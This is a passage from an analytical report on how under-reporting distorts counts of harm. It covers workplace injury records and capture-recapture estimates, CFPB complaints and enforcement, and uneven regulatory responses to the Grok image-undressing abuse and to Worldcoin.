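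Two audits of American logs found that employers under-recorded injuries with lost workdays more than injuries overall. In 1987, they had under-recorded all injuries by about 10% but those with lost workdays by about 25%. In 1998, the figures were 11% and 22 to 23%. The Australian researchers expected the reverse, that the injuries left after each stage of filtering would be "fewer and more severe". If so, a count of severe harms would be more reliable than a count of all harms.

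Misclassification may explain much of this. In the four-state interviews, most employers recognised a hypothetical injury as recordable, but many failed to classify it as involving days away from work. Such a case is counted in the total but not among the serious cases, just as Joseph's incident can be in a database but missing from its count of severe harms.

### How two incomplete lists can estimate a total

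A single list can't reveal how many injuries it lacks, but two overlapping lists can give an estimate. The method, capture-recapture, comes partly from wildlife biology: researchers tag some fish, release them and see how many fish in the next catch have tags. For injuries, let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the two lists and m the number of cases on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (m / n₂) should be about the same as the share of all N injuries that appear on the first (n₁ / N). Rearranging gives:

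N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose 1,000 workers are injured, employers log 500 of them and clinics record 400. The log covers half of all injuries, so if the lists are independent, it should include about half of the clinics' cases, or 200. The formula gives 500 × 400 / 200 = 1,000. The two lists contain 700 different people, so the estimate adds 300 who are on neither list.

The estimate is wrong if being on one list changes the chance of being on the other. If workers who tell a supervisor tend to end up on both lists, the overlap might be 300, and the estimate falls to 667. If the clinics mostly treat people whose employers keep poor logs, the overlap might be 100, and the estimate rises to 2,000.

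Cases that neither list can capture are a worse problem, because nothing in the data reveals them. If 400 of the 1,000 workers tell nobody, and each list independently records half of the other 600, the lists have 300 cases each and share 150. The formula gives 600, which is the correct number of workers who told someone but misses the other 400.

### Michigan and later linkage studies

*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to Michigan. It matched individual workers across the BLS survey and compensation records, using cases from 1999 to 2001 in which the worker was off for more than seven days. In an average year, the survey represented 30,800 such cases. Compensation records added 48,579, and only 13,685 cases were in both. The survey missed 61% of the 79,379 known cases. Capture-recapture raised the estimated total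 to 95,033 and the share the survey missed to 68%.

The 61% figure is more reliable because it requires no assumption about unrecorded cases. Putting the Michigan totals directly into the formula would give about 140,000, well above the published 95,033, which came from separate estimates for different injury types and workplaces.

Rosenman and colleagues also estimated that Michigan had 869,034 work injuries and illnesses of all kinds a year, three times the official 281,567. This estimate is even less certain because it assumes that the survey missed short absences and injuries without lost time at the same rate as long absences. A comparison by company instead of by person suggested that the survey had caught 74% of all cases, but it overstated the survey's completeness by treating cases at the same company as the same people.

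Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, extended the work to six more states. These are their unadjusted figures for lost-time injuries from 1998 to 2001:

| State | BLS survey | Compensation claims | Estimated total | Survey's share | Claims' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 110,312 | 200,254 | 211,061 | 52% | 95% |
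| West Virginia | 37,191 | 45,645 | 49,858 | 75% | 92% |
| Oregon | 75,978 | 106,585 | 136,106 | 56% | 78% |
| Wisconsin | 152,069 | 176,799 | 241,163 | 63% | 73% |
| New Mexico | 16,950 | 23,259 | 35,088 | 48% | 66% |
| Minnesota | 117,154 | 112,251 | 173,227 | 68% | 65% |

The same federal survey is used in all six states under the same rules, but it captures an estimated 48% to 68% of injuries in five of them and 75% in the sixth. This differential under-counting changes how the states rank. Minnesota had more injuries than Washington in the survey, but Washington had 22% more in the estimated totals.

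That reversal depends on the lists being independent. Boden and Ozonoff expect some positive dependence, since the same person in a firm may fill in the survey and file the claims, but two lists alone can't show how much. Dependence would change the estimated number of injuries on neither list, which is 5,159 in Washington and 19,738 in Minnesota if the lists are independent. If the odds of a compensation claim were three times as high for injuries in the survey as for other injuries, both numbers would triple and Washington would still have the higher total, about 221,000 injuries to Minnesota's 213,000. At five times the odds, Minnesota would have the higher total, about 252,000 to 232,000.

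Sweden's two sources of injury records are closer to independent, because employers report to the national register while workers report directly to an insurer. In *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021) used both sources to estimate that 22.6% of 2013 injuries to workers with insecure jobs and low incomes appeared in neither, compared with 15.0% for workers in standard employment.

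Severe injuries were less likely to be missing from the records. Only 3.4% of injuries that led to a hospital stay were missing from both lists, compared with 18.1% of those with no hospital or specialist care. But even among hospital cases, insecure workers' injuries were still missing more often than standard employees' (7.3% compared with 2.9%), although the 7.3% figure is based on only 115 recorded cases. The study left out the self-employed and firms with fewer than ten employees, where reporting may be worse.

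### Severe injuries that employers must report

Since January 2015, OSHA has required employers to report every work-related hospital admission, amputation or lost eye within 24 hours, and every death within eight hours. This leaves much less room for judgement, because the reports don't depend on sampling or counting days, and an amputation is hard to mistake for a minor injury.

Many employers still don't report severe injuries. *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2018) cites a Massachusetts study that took 120 of the most serious amputations from compensation records and found that employers had reported 38 of them. According to OSHA (2019), Nebraska employers failed to report more than 65% of 42 amputations on time.

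The gaps are far from even. Rosenman, Reilly and Wang (2024), in *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Surveillance Data*, give these shares for amputations in Michigan:

| Employer | Amputations reported to OSHA |
|---|---|
| All | 42% |
| Unionised | 93% |
| Large | 68% |
| Small | 18% |
| Accommodation and food services | 13% |

These reports make small employers look almost four times safer, relative to large ones, than they are.

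For hospital stays, Reilly and colleagues found that Michigan employers had reported 1,260 of the 2,887 known cases, or 43.6%. Employers reported at most that share, because there may be cases that nobody identified. The employers' list and the hospitals' list of 2,238 shared only 611 people. If the two lists were independent, there would be about 4,600 cases in total, and employers would have reported 27% of them. Employers also filed 257 reports that the researchers discarded because they didn't qualify, such as those for heart attacks and emergency visits without an overnight stay.

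Part of the problem was that many small and mid-sized firms didn't know about the new duty. A 2016 evaluation by OSHA's then head also found that some employers thought they risked little by not reporting. OSHA raised the basic penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 that year, but its staff often didn't impose one. The Office of Inspector General examined 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers had reported 2 to 47 days after the event, and concluded that OSHA should have issued a penalty in 17 of them.

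Even a reported injury doesn't always lead to an inspection. From January 2015 to April 2017, OSHA carried out 10,475 inspections in response to reports, while employers investigated themselves in 14,834 cases. The Office of Inspector General estimated that in 87% of the employer investigations, OSHA either hadn't documented why it let the employer investigate or closed the case without enough evidence that the hazard was gone. An area director decides whether OSHA inspects or the employer investigates, so whether an injury led to an inspection depends on that decision as well as on the injury.

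Employers filed 9,034 severe injury reports with OSHA for 2024, including 7,327 hospital admissions and 2,426 amputations, with some reports involving both. These aren't national totals, because federal OSHA covers only about half of American workers, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). In the early years, employers filed roughly 10,000 reports a year. The fall could mean fewer injuries or fewer reports. Under-reporting persists in Michigan, at least, where Michigan State University's *Tracking Work-Related Amputations in Michigan* (2026) still finds significantly more amputations each year than the traditional sources do.

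### Why deaths are harder to hide

A worker can decide not to mention a bad back, and a manager can classify a deep cut as a first-aid case. A death is much harder to hide or reclassify because doctors, police, medical examiners and relatives all learn of it, and most of them have no stake in the employer's safety record. Some OSHA offices check with medical examiners to make sure they have heard of every fatal case.

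A death's connection with work is easier to hide than the death itself. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences report showed that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) employer survey had missed half of acute work-related deaths. The BLS responded with a separate census of fatal injuries, which combines several sources and doesn't depend on the employer knowing about the death or reporting it. Rosenman and colleagues point out that nobody built an equivalent for nonfatal injuries. Missed connections would also weaken records of AI incidents, since a coroner may record a suicide without learning that the person had spent months talking to a chatbot.

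Official records also miss deaths in rich countries with established inspectorates. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* compared four Norwegian registers. The labour inspectorate had the most complete figures for residents who worked on land, but the administrative and insurance registers both missed cases, partly because they defined "accident" differently. The study also tested capture-recapture, and the estimates from two registers were consistent with the number of deaths found across all four.

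The gap between Brazil's records is much larger, at least for injuries and illnesses. *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports* gives an annual average of 170,429 notifications in the health system and 651,341 in the social security system, although the health system's list is supposed to cover the whole country. Earlier Brazilian studies found that work-related deaths were under-registered too.

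Where registers are this incomplete, international totals depend partly on estimates. One way to estimate fatal injuries is to take death rates by industry from countries with good records and multiply them by the number of workers elsewhere. Suppose a country has 10 million farm workers and reports 40 deaths among them. At a borrowed rate of 15 deaths per 100,000 workers, the estimate is 1,500. If the real rate could be anywhere from 10 to 30, the real number of deaths could be from 1,000 to 3,000. Even the lower end is 25 times the reported figure. The method can reveal an implausibly low count, but it can't show that one poorly recorded country is safer than another, because it applies the same borrowed rate to both.

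Deaths from disease are more uncertain, because a cancer may appear decades after the exposure and look the same as one with another cause. They also make up most of the total. The Brazilian study cites an estimate of 2.93 million work-related deaths worldwide in 2019. Injury deaths, which are the hardest to hide, were only 11.3% of these, or about 330,000.

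## What do consumer complaints and enforcement records show?

US employers have to log serious injuries, but no one has to keep a public log of customers overcharged by a bank. Records of consumer harm mostly begin when a customer complains, and few victims do. Complaints can also rise while official action falls. In 2025, complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for products such as loans and bank accounts, doubled, while the agency almost stopped opening enforcement cases.

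### Four counts of the same harm

A figure for consumer harm may count the people harmed, the people who complain, the complaints a regulator pursues, or the cases that end in redress or a penalty. The last three can change even if the number of people harmed stays the same.

| Quantity | Usual source | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Surveys, or the firm's own records | In surveys, whether people noticed the harm |
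| People who complain | Complaint databases | Trust, publicity, how easy it is to file |
| Complaints a regulator pursues | Lists of examinations and cases | Staff, legal powers, priorities |
| Cases that end in redress or a penalty | Judgments and orders | Settlements, appeals, new leadership |

A complaint count depends on only the first two of the four chances that make up the response probability r, recognising the harm and complaining, while an enforcement count depends on all four. The basic argument for preferring complaints is that fewer steps give institutions less room to distort a comparison. But people can also complain about harm that never happened, and r does not account for that.

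### How few fraud victims tell an official body

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud and deceptive business practices in the US, has sponsored surveys of the public's experience of fraud. The surveys include people who never complained, so they measure harm separately from complaints. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used the 2005, 2011 and 2017 surveys and found that victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases.

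Grosz and Raval cite surveys in which only 5% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that takes complaints about companies. A regulator that pursued every complaint would therefore learn of at most 5 in every 100 victims from those complaints, although its investigations might uncover others.

Surveys miss people who don't know that they lost money, but company records can include them. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, by FTC economist Raval, takes nine law enforcement cases with data on the affected consumers and compares these victims with the complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, a national complaint database. *What Determines Consumer Complaints?* (Raval, 2016) gives figures for individual cases. One had 12,311,307 victims and 4,271 complaints, or about one complaint for every 2,900 victims. Another had 2,010,169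 victims and 1,403 complaints, or about one for every 1,400.

These rates are far below 5%. Part of the gap probably comes from people who never noticed a small charge or didn't consider it fraud. They would appear in the company's records but wouldn't call themselves victims in a survey. Some complaints may also have gone to bodies that don't share them with Consumer Sentinel. All nine cases had already drawn official action, perhaps because of complaints, so victims of frauds that nobody pursued may complain even less.

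### Which communities complain less?

One neighbourhood may produce more complaints than another because it has more fraud or because its residents are more willing to complain. Raval separated the two explanations by comparing complaints with known victims, using the demographics of each ZIP code. Consumer Action's *Hardest hit consumers are underreporting fraud problems* (2018) quotes that year's version of the study as finding that, relative to the rate of victimisation, complaints were 44% less likely from heavily Black areas and 36% less likely from heavily Hispanic areas.

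*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) examined millions of complaints and found more complaints per person in heavily Black communities, as well as in richer, older, more educated and more urban ones. Heavily Hispanic communities had fewer complaints per person.

An invented example shows how these findings fit together. Three areas have the same population, and 5% of victims complain in the first.

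| Area | Victims | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Heavily Black | 1,000 | 2.8% (44% lower) | 28 |
| Heavily Hispanic | 500 | 3.2% (36% lower) | 16 |

The heavily Black area has two and a half times as many victims as the mostly white one, but only 1.4 times as many complaints. The heavily Hispanic area has more victims than the mostly white one but fewer complaints, so a regulator that ranked areas by complaints would put those two in the wrong order.

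Complaints still carry some information about harm. *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, an early, four-case version of Raval's research, found more complaints in areas with more victims. It compares areas, so it can't show which individuals within an area complained. Easier forms may not be enough to close the gaps in who complains, since the large difference between white and non-white consumers remained after the FTC redesigned its complaint website.

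### Estimating how fast people report

Researchers rarely have a list of victims, but when many people can see the same problem, repeated reports can partly make up for the missing list. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) shows this using residents' reports to city departments about problems such as fallen trees.

A city that gets few reports from a neighbourhood can't tell whether few trees fell or few residents reported them. It also doesn't know when a tree fell. But after the first report, the city knows that the tree is there, and any further reports before a crew deals with it show how quickly residents report such things. If λ is the average number of reports per tree per day, then:

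λ ≈ repeat reports / total days observed

The reporting rate, λ, excludes the first report of each tree, because without it the tree wouldn't be in the data. Suppose a city follows 200 fallen trees in each of two neighbourhoods for 10 days after the first report, which makes 2,000 tree-days in each. Residents send 300 repeat reports in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second, so λ is 0.15 reports per tree per day in the first and 0.05 in the second. The average wait for a first report is 1/λ, or about 7 days in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. If a tree lies in the road for 30 days, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−30λ), which is about 1% in the first neighbourhood and 22% in the second, so a threefold difference in reporting rates produces about a twentyfold difference in the share of trees missed.

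The method assumes that reports arrive independently and at the same steady rate before and after the first one. It also assumes that the tree stays there throughout the period and that the city recognises repeat reports about the same tree. The estimate is too low if residents don't report a tree because they think a neighbour already has, and too high if one report prompts neighbours to report the tree too. It can also overstate how quickly a neighbourhood reports, because trees that few people pass are less likely to enter the data.

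Liu and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 reports to New York City's parks department and over 900,000 to two Chicago departments. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, even after the researchers controlled for the characteristics of the incidents. In New York, reporting was faster where population density, income, and the shares of white residents and college graduates were higher.

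The method would be hard to use for AI incidents because it needs independent reports of the same event. Anyone on the street can report a fallen tree, but a person whose benefit payments stop may be the only one who knows. An incident database may hold several articles about the same event, but they aren't independent because journalists follow up one another's stories.

### The CFPB since 2025

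Complaints to the CFPB were rising well before its leadership changed in 2025. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists 352,400 complaints for 2019, 994,000 for 2021 and 1,657,600 for 2023. Complaints then roughly doubled in both 2024 and 2025. The table shows the recent figures alongside the agency's staff and cases.

| Year | Complaints | Staff | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
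| 2024 | 3,187,900 received | 1,758 in September | Historical range of 8 to 56 new cases a year |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 received | 1,748 in January | Nearly 20 cases dropped, and one new case from April |
| 2026 | Almost 5.4 million sent to companies by September | 1,069 in July | No further new case by October |

The 2024 staff figure comes from Orrick's *CFPB issues 2024 Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The later staff figures come from *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the changes. The 2026 complaint figure isn't directly comparable with the two above it, because the CFPB doesn't send every complaint to a company. In *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*, Bracken (2026) reports that the CFPB sent companies roughly 5.4 million complaints in all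 of 2025, so companies received about as many in the first nine months of 2026.

*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of firms and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Counts of dropped cases differ. Consumer groups had counted at least 22 by August 2025, according to WTOP's *Trump's CFPB Has Dropped More Than 20 Cases* (2025). The bureau itself counted nearly 20 through December, plus more than 20 final orders that it ended or changed, according to EconoTimes' *Democratic Senators Seek CFPB Revival After Complaint Surge* (2026).

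A severity scale that reserved its upper levels for harms that led to a new CFPB case would show severe harm falling by about 98%. Legum and colleagues put the historical average at about 29 new cases a year, compared with one in the 19 months from April 2025 to October 2026.

The CFPB doesn't attribute the change to a fall in harm. According to GAO, the agency's stated aims are to reduce regulatory burden and respect the legal limits on its authority. Acting director Russell Vought has said that the changes reverse earlier "overreach" and focus on harms within the agency's remit. Senior officials told reporters that the previous administration should never have pursued some of the cases. If they are right, the earlier counts included actions that didn't deserve a high grade, while their critics' view implies that the later counts leave out severe harm. Under either view, the number of cases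 changed because the agency changed its policy.

The dropped cases could also make individual grades misleading. In 2024 the CFPB found that Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, had wrongly charged members $80.2 million in overdraft fees. The CFPB ordered refunds and a $15 million fine, but cancelled the refund order in July 2025. Legum and colleagues report that Navy Federal had paid the fine but refunded none of the fees. A scale based on penalties would still grade the case as severe, while one based on redress would lower its grade, even though the members were no better off.

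The agency also dropped a lawsuit against Capital One six weeks after filing it. The suit accused the bank of misleading savers and avoiding paying more than $2 billion in interest. New York's attorney general later filed a similar suit, so the severity grade might depend on whether the grader looked beyond federal authorities.

In its one new case, the CFPB fined Synapse Financial Technologies $1. The firm had failed to account for between $60 million and $90 million of customers' deposits. It was bankrupt, so a large fine would have achieved little, but a scale based on penalty size would rank this case below almost any other.

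### Did more people suffer harm, or did filing get easier?

The surge in complaints doesn't show that consumer harm doubled either. Credit reports are companies' records of how people have handled debts, and a bad one can make it harder to get a loan. Complaints about credit reporting made up 88% of the total in 2025. The CFPB's figures imply that these complaints had grown almost 38-fold since 2019, from about 155,000 to 5.8 million, while all other complaints had grown about fourfold, from roughly 198,000 to 829,000.

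The CFPB blames much of the growth in complaints on credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge bad entries in their credit reports and sometimes hide their involvement. It also points to social media influencers and to AI agents that can file complaints on their own. In its annual report, the agency argues that these tools help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and baseless complaints, which makes real grievances harder to address.

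Companies' responses support some of this. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, and another 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved. Together they made up about 9% of the complaints the CFPB had sent to companies. The published totals already exclude duplicates that the agency or a company spotted, so those duplicates don't explain the rise. For false complaints to account for all of the growth between 2024 and 2025, they would have had to make up at least 52% of the 2025 total. The true share of false complaints could be well above 9%, but no one has measured it.

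The companies' own judgements are uneven too. One national credit reporting agency made more than 90% of the returns for suspected fraud, either because it attracted far more fraud than its competitors or because it applied the label more readily. Companies closed 40% of credit reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record. This suggests many complaints had some basis, although a company might sometimes find it cheaper to change an entry than to dispute the complaint.

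Differences between states are another reason for caution. In 2025, Georgia had the most complaints per person of any state and Vermont had the fewest, at about 4,830 and 217 per 100,000 people using the 2020 census, a 22-fold gap. Excluding complaints about credit reporting, the rates are about 514 and 67, still almost an eightfold gap. Georgians may well have more trouble with lenders than Vermonters do, but it is hard to believe they have 22 times as much.

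Some automated complaints are genuine. If an AI agent helps someone file a complaint they would otherwise have abandoned, the database gains a real case, but the number of people harmed stays the same.

Official action can also increase complaints, much as publicity increases reports of drug reactions. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, found that complaints from servicemembers spiked after the CFPB acted against Navy Federal. But official action can't easily explain the record complaint totals since 2025, because the agency was bringing almost no new cases in that period.

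Complaints rose by an average of more than 75% against companies whose cases the CFPB had abandoned, according to a *Guardian* analysis described by EconoTimes, and 17 of the 23 companies had more complaints. But publicly posted complaints as a whole rose by 133%, from about 2.7 million in 2024 to 6.3 million in 2026 to date, so the companies with dropped cases don't stand out. A better test of whether the retreat from enforcement led firms to treat customers worse would compare each company with similar firms that the CFPB had never sued, product by product.

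Outside credit reporting, complaint trends differ widely. Debt collection complaints rose from 109,900 in 2023 to 207,800 in 2024, according to Culhane's *CFPB releases annual report on Fair Debt Collection Practices Act*, and reached 387,400 in 2025. Some of these may also come from attempts to clean up credit reports. Complaints from people struggling to pay their mortgages rose by only 16% in 2025, from 5,144 to 5,962, according to Mortgage Professional America's *What CFPB servicer complaints are signaling to mortgage brokers right now*.

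GAO judged the complaint data reliable enough to describe trends in the number and types of complaints sent to companies, but that doesn't make them reliable for trends in harm. Bracken reports that the CFPB didn't answer GAO's questions about how it maintains and analyses the data, and that GAO couldn't independently verify the CFPB's concerns about abuse. The CFPB's general counsel called the criticism misleading and said the complaint system was working well.

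### When complaints are the better proxy

Mortgage complaints to the CFPB are probably a better guide to trends in consumer harm since 2025 than its enforcement record. The complaints show little sign of mass filing, and the 16% rise in those from struggling borrowers may plausibly reflect a change in hardship, whereas the 98% fall in new enforcement cases reflects a change of policy. Complaints are most useful for comparisons within one product over a short period, when who files and how they file have changed little.

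That condition may not hold for long. The CFPB now tells people to dispute an error with the credit reporting company before complaining to the agency. If this reduces complaints, the drop won't mean that credit reports have become more accurate.

Complaint totals are a poor guide to severity, even when every complaint is genuine. Companies reported paying $104.8 million in relief in response to complaints from 2025, a figure the CFPB hasn't verified. Complaints about checking and savings accounts made up only 1.6% of the total but led to 57% of the relief, while complaints about credit reporting made up 88% and led to 2%. Relief is an imperfect measure too, since an error in a credit report can prevent someone from getting a home loan without leading to any payment.

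The text of a complaint can include more detail about what the person lost. ProPublica journalists used these published accounts in several investigations, as Jacobs (2026) reports in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing the accounts, arguing that they had little benefit and often misled people. Outside researchers can still count complaints but will find it harder to grade new ones by harm.

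Enforcement records establish the facts of a particular case better than complaints do. The CFPB checks that a complainant has a relationship with the company but not whether the allegations are true (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Private Education Loan Ombudsman receives record number of complaints*, 2026). An investigation can establish much more, and the one at Navy Federal quantified members' losses. That figure is still useful for grading severity even though the agency has cancelled the refunds.

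Complaints and enforcement records both fail as proxies for harm when victims don't know they were harmed, or when a regulator chooses its cases from complaints and some communities complain less than others. They also fail for credit reporting since 2025, because the CFPB has nearly stopped bringing cases and nobody knows how many of the complaints are genuine. A better count would have to come from surveys or from companies' own records, like the victim lists that Raval used. In Joseph's case, the benefits office could provide it, because its payment records should show everyone whose money stopped after the model flagged them.

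## How unevenly do courts and regulators respond to AI harms?

Indonesia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, on 10 January 2026, a week after news reports that people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation two days later and was still working on it in October. Women in Nigeria suffered the same abuse, but early coverage gives no sign that an authority there took formal action. The AI system was the same in all three countries, so it can't explain these differences.

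### One chatbot, many authorities

xAI gave all users Grok's image tools in December 2025, according to a lawsuit that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes. On the social media platform X, a user could post a short request and Grok would alter a photograph of a real person. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 1329.

Estimates of the scale are hard to reconcile. The University of Cape Town's *Harmscapes* gives at least 1.8 million images over nine days, an average of about 8,300 an hour. That average is higher than the peak of 6,700 an hour that Gomez and colleagues cite, probably because the two counts used different definitions or methods. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. These are all overall figures, and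 nobody can calculate a response probability for Indonesia or Britain without knowing how many victims each country had.

The authorities' actions are much better documented. The early entries below come mainly from Hendrix and Jahangir's *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (2026) and Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

| Jurisdiction | First steps in 2026 | Latest known position |
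|---|---|---|
| India | 2 January: ministry orders removal and a report within 72 hours | 8 January: government not fully satisfied with X's reply |
| France | 2 January: Paris prosecutors say they will investigate | 7 May: judicial investigation opened |
| Australia | 7 January: regulator says it is investigating | January: reports about adult images under assessment |
| European Union | 8 January: Commission orders X to keep documents; 26 January: formal investigation | 3 December: no outcome |
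| Indonesia | 10 January: temporary block | January: X executives summoned |
| Malaysia | 11 January: temporary block; 13 January: legal action announced | 23 January: access restored |
| United Kingdom | 12 January: formal investigation | 14 October: investigation narrowed but open |
| United States | 14 January: California demands answers | 23 November: Virginia and Oregon sue |
| Canada | 15 January: privacy investigation widened | April: investigation open |
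| Brazil | 20 January: authorities give xAI 30 days to stop the images | April: investigation open |
| Philippines | Block in place by 21 January | 21 January: access to return |
| Ireland | 17 February: privacy investigation on behalf of the EU | February: investigation open |
| Spain | By 17 February: government orders prosecutors to investigate X and two other firms | February: investigation ordered |
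| Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | January: public backlash | No known block, investigation or fine |

None of these actions is a fine. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that the fine was for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers. A grader who searched for fines against X could easily mistake it for a penalty over the Grok images.

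### Quick blocks and slow investigations

In mid-January, anyone grading harm by official action would have rated it worst in Indonesia and Malaysia, which had both imposed blocks. Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026) contrasted those blocks with the more gradual steps in Britain and the EU, and attributed much of the difference to national politics. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days. The French case began with an announcement and has since included a raid on X's Paris office and a summons for Elon Musk, who did not appear. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that prosecutors wanted judges to place Musk and three companies under formal investigation.

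A scale that ranks a block above an investigation would therefore place Malaysia above France, while one that ranks criminal proceedings highest would do the reverse. Neither ranking measures how many Malaysian or French women Grok digitally undressed. Malaysia's regulator called its block "preventive" and imposed it while legal processes were ongoing. It didn't need to establish how much harm had happened, whereas a fine usually requires a finding first.

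Counting by country is also misleading because authorities divide their work. The Irish data protection authority leads on EU privacy law for X because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*. If the Austrian authority opened no case of its own, that would not be evidence that the regulator was weak or that Austrians were unharmed.

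In the United States, no federal regulatory agency had responded by 16 January. Ten months later, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection laws. Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be decided at trial. The penalty would be $25 million if the court counted 10,000 images as separate violations, but $25,000 if it counted ten misleading statements. On a scale based on penalty size, the severity rating would depend on how the court counted violations. The company says that it tightened protections promptly and that people who misuse Grok should face prosecution.

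Rankin also notes that both lawsuits draw heavily on investigative reporting by news outlets. The official action here began with those press reports, and a court has yet to test them. Official action is nonetheless often presented as stronger evidence than a press report.

### Where no official action is known

Moyo (2026) reports in *African voices unite against Grok's AI image abuse* that Kenyans, South Africans and Nigerians joined the backlash in the first days of January. Regulators were among those raising the alarm, but a warning is not an investigation or a ruling. In South Africa, a media organisation sent letters of demand to the government and X. Bird argues in *Grok's undress feature violates South Africans' rights, and must be stopped now* that the feature breached several constitutional rights. South Africa may therefore have had applicable law and people ready to complain,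 but no official action that a grader could look up.

There is direct evidence of the harm in Nigeria. *When technology fails women* (Brown, 2026) reproduces posts in which X users asked Grok to sexualise women. TechCabal's *The men undressing women with X's Grok* opens with an online smear against a young woman that followed a June 2025 video, half a year before the worldwide reaction. The evidence that authorities did not act is weaker, because one may have written to X privately or acted later without much coverage. A careful grader could therefore enter "no known action" at most.

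xAI's own response also depended on national law. On 14 January it said it had stopped users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming them. If the company meant this literally, people in countries without a suitable law got less protection and also had less chance of an official action.

Suppose users in each of two countries try to make 1,000 such images a month, and only one country has a law against it. There, the location block stops 70% of the images, and authorities act on 1 in 50 of the remaining 300, so six actions are recorded. In the other country, all 1,000 images are made and no actions are recorded, so the lack of a law both increases the harm and keeps it out of the record.

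The 70% figure is invented, and the real block was incomplete. The Jerusalem Post reported in April that xAI's curbs had slowed the flow of abusive images without stopping it. One can infer from the company's announcement that countries without a law ended up with more images, but nobody has measured this. Firms do have a reason to respond unevenly, though. BISI's *Deepfake Regulation Accelerates After Grok Controversy* argues that without joint procedures, platforms can fit their response to the most demanding regulators and give the rest lower priority.

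### Why did Kenya act on Worldcoin?

Poorer countries also act against AI harms. Indonesia's block is one example, and Kenya's response to Worldcoin is a stronger one. Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project, co-founded by Sam Altman, that scans people's irises to verify that they are human and gives them digital tokens in return. Kenya's government suspended it in August 2023, days after its worldwide launch. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court found that Worldcoin had broken data protection law and ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data.

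Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting data in March 2024, seven months after Kenya suspended it, although income per person is more than ten times higher in Spain. Authorities in Portugal, Hong Kong, South Korea, Brazil and Indonesia also acted. A scale based on official action would have rated the scanning as serious in Kenya before Spain, for reasons unrelated to what a scan does to a person.

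Comparing Kenya's responses to Worldcoin and Grok is more revealing than comparing Kenya with Spain. Kenya did not become much poorer or lose its data protection law between the two cases. But Worldcoin had brought scanning devices and staff into the country, and crowds queued in public to use the devices. Officials could see the scanning and order people in Kenya to stop it. Grok needed no premises there. This difference in physical presence may explain the uneven response, but that is an inference from two cases, and officials may have had other reasons, such as concern about cryptocurrency.

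National wealth is therefore a separate factor from legal power, political will and enforcement capacity. Britain has a well-established regulator, Ofcom, but Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that the regulator can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that form of generation. Suppose two women in Leeds discover that ex-partners have made the same kind of image of them, one through Grok on X and the other in the separate app. Only the first image would fall within Ofcom's investigation, even if Ofcom had more money.

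Political will varies even within a government. Ireland's communications minister said in January that users, not X, were responsible for the images, which the *Irish Examiner* described as a break with other ministers. Vergnolle says that the US administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the law behind the Commission's investigation. If the Commission closed the case, the reason could be that pressure or a lack of proof.

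Authorities can also pool their powers, which a count of each agency's staff would not measure. In Brazil, the data regulator, consumer authority and federal prosecutors worked together on their recommendations to xAI, according to IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*.

### Enforcement capacity

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but by October 2026 it had collected less than 2% of the value of the fines it had imposed. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, reported 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in all. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000.

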